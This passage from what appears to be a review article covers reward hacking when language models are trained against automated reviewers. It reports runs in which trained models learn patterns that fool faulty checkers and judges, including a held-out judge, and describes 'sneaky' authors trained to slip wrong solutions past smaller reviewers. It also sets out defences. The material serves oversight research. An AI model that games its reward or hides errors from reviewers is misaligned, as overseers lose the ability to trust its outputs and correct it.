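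Training can also use a majority vote as the reward, treating the group's most common answer as correct. This can work on small sets of questions, but in larger runs the author model eventually learns to give consistent answers whether or not they are correct. When a wrong answer wins the vote, each training step makes it more common. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in some 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Using a proof checker to screen the majority answer brought results level with those from training on true answers (averages of 35.40 and 35.56 for one model).

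### Errors shared within a training group

GRPO, the group-based training method described above, compares each answer with its group. This is supposed to average out the reviewer's random errors, but it works only if those errors differ within the group. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured the correlation between errors in nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored by programs that compare answers with a key. The correlation within a group was 0.53. By the same formula as for repeated samples and panels of judges, eight answers count as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7 independent ones.

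A likely cause is that answers to one question tend to share a format. If a checker can't read square roots, it may reject all the right answers in a group. Xin found correlations of 0.69 for answers with square roots and 0.47 for fractions, but almost none for answers that differed only in a unit label. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the group provides no reward signal.

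The correlation probably overstates the problem. A hard question can produce eight similar results, and Xin acknowledges that this may explain part of the correlation. Xin computed the correlation from the programs' verdicts without human labels, which makes it harder to separate a checker's mistakes from the author's. The study did not train a model, so it doesn't show how much these shared errors would harm training.

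Xin argues that adding more checkers would not help, because the errors are shared among answers, not among checkers. That seems too strong, since a checker that could read square roots would correct the whole group, and in Xin's tests the most accurate checker differed by type of answer.

### Mistakes by stronger authors

A reviewer's error rate can also rise without any exploitation, because the author improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models review each other's answers to questions in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its acceptance could therefore multiply the odds that an answer was correct by at most 3.1 for the weaker author and 1.2 for the stronger one.

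The comparison used problems on which every author had made at least one mistake, so harder questions are less likely to explain this result than they are to explain Rajput and colleagues' similar one. Zhou and colleagues found that weak authors more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Strong authors might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, leaving little for the reviewer to notice.

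Problem difficulty mainly affected false rejections. Reviewers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and on hard problems their own solution was more often wrong. In the hardest quarter of problems, 39% of false rejections contained such a mistake.

Using a larger reviewer did not help much with strong authors. On problems of medium difficulty, GPT-4o improved weak authors' results far more than Qwen2.5-7B did, but the gap narrowed for strong authors because both reviewers missed most of their errors. Reviewing did help weaker authors catch up. On fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points before GPT-4o reviewed their answers and by 2.5 afterwards. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, because the smaller model still did not overtake the larger one, and the two were much closer in ability than the weakest models and GPT-4o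 were.

Zhou and colleagues compared finished models and did not train any against a reviewer. But their result suggests that a reviewer will become less reliable as training improves the author, even if the author never finds a loophole.

### Training authors to be checkable

Another approach is to train the author to write answers that a weaker reviewer can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. They trained one large model in two roles, as a helpful author and a sneaky author, with a much smaller model as the reviewer. The large model was rewarded for convincing the reviewer with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role.

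In each round of training, a fresh reviewer learned to tell right from wrong solutions using examples from all the earlier authors, and then the authors trained against it. The aim was a reviewer that accepts the helpful author's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution that a model of the same kind could write. This is a much stronger requirement than a low false acceptance rate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same distinction between a limit that holds for every strategy an author might use and an average over a set of tasks. An average may include very few of the answers that an author would find by searching.

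Kirchner and colleagues could not prove the stronger property for neural networks, so they measured how much training new sneaky authors needed to fool the reviewer. They needed more in later rounds, and larger reviewers were harder to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a reviewer with a hundredth of the author's computing power. A reviewer with a thousandth of the author's computing power remained vulnerable for several more rounds.

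Success depended on the reviewer's size relative to the author's. Training became unstable when the reviewer was another ten times smaller. When the reviewer was as large as the author, the reviewer did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky author can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. This second result is a concern for systems in which one model plays both roles, although the training settings may not have suited these sizes.

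Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people benefited, giving human checkers 45 seconds per solution. As the rounds went on, the checkers judged the helpful author's solutions more accurately and quickly. They became worse at spotting the sneaky author's errors, although that result came from a pilot study with design flaws. When the researchers trained an author only to get right answers, its solutions became harder for people to judge.

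Making solutions checkable reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful author reached about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by splitting the author into two models. One solves the problem, and the other learns to rewrite the solution so that a reviewer can check it, without changing the answer.

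| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with rewriter | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game | 22.3% |

The rewriter kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the two should have nearly equal accuracy. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also used small, old models, and they suggest that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because the model writing the solution had no room to reason first.

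### Defences that researchers have tested

The most direct defence is to retrain the reviewer on the author's new answers, as in the game. Li and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, searched for inputs that their judge wrongly accepted and trained it to reject them. The average number of false acceptances per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had collapsed did so again. A fresh search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Retraining therefore has to continue while the author trains, with labels that don't come from the reviewer.

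True answers can supply those labels, but training may need them often. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at every tenth training step, stalled runs recovered. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the model being trained still produced the pattern that triggered the false acceptances, but combined it with correct arithmetic, so the faulty checker remained just as easy to fool.

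A held-out reviewer, whose verdicts are not used in training, can show that the reward has stopped tracking quality. Gupta and Joshi cite a medical test in which a strong judge scored answers against a written list of criteria. Its scores showed no growing error, yet judges working without the list preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% of the prompts. The criteria were at fault, so a better judge using the same list would not have found the problem.

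Held-out reviewers can also share the weakness. In another case from the same review, the developers trained an author against judges that reason before answering and used a separate judge as the standard. The author learned to write answers that fooled both, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. In a different test, an auditing agent that examined training runs without access to the judge did better. It flagged all six runs in which the author had exploited its reward, though six runs are too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

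The evidence for human audits is more indirect. When people inspected programs that had passed weak tests but failed stronger ones, they found that only about half were actually wrong, so an audit can correct errors in the tests used as ground truth as well as errors by the reviewer. The 45-second checks in Kirchner and colleagues' study suggest that a hurried audit may miss errors that an author has learned to hide.

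An audit also needs a random sample of the current author's accepted answers. If at least 5% of them are wrong, a sample of 60 will include an error about 95% of the time. It would also help to sample separately from answers accepted on late attempts, where a system that retries makes most of its mistakes.
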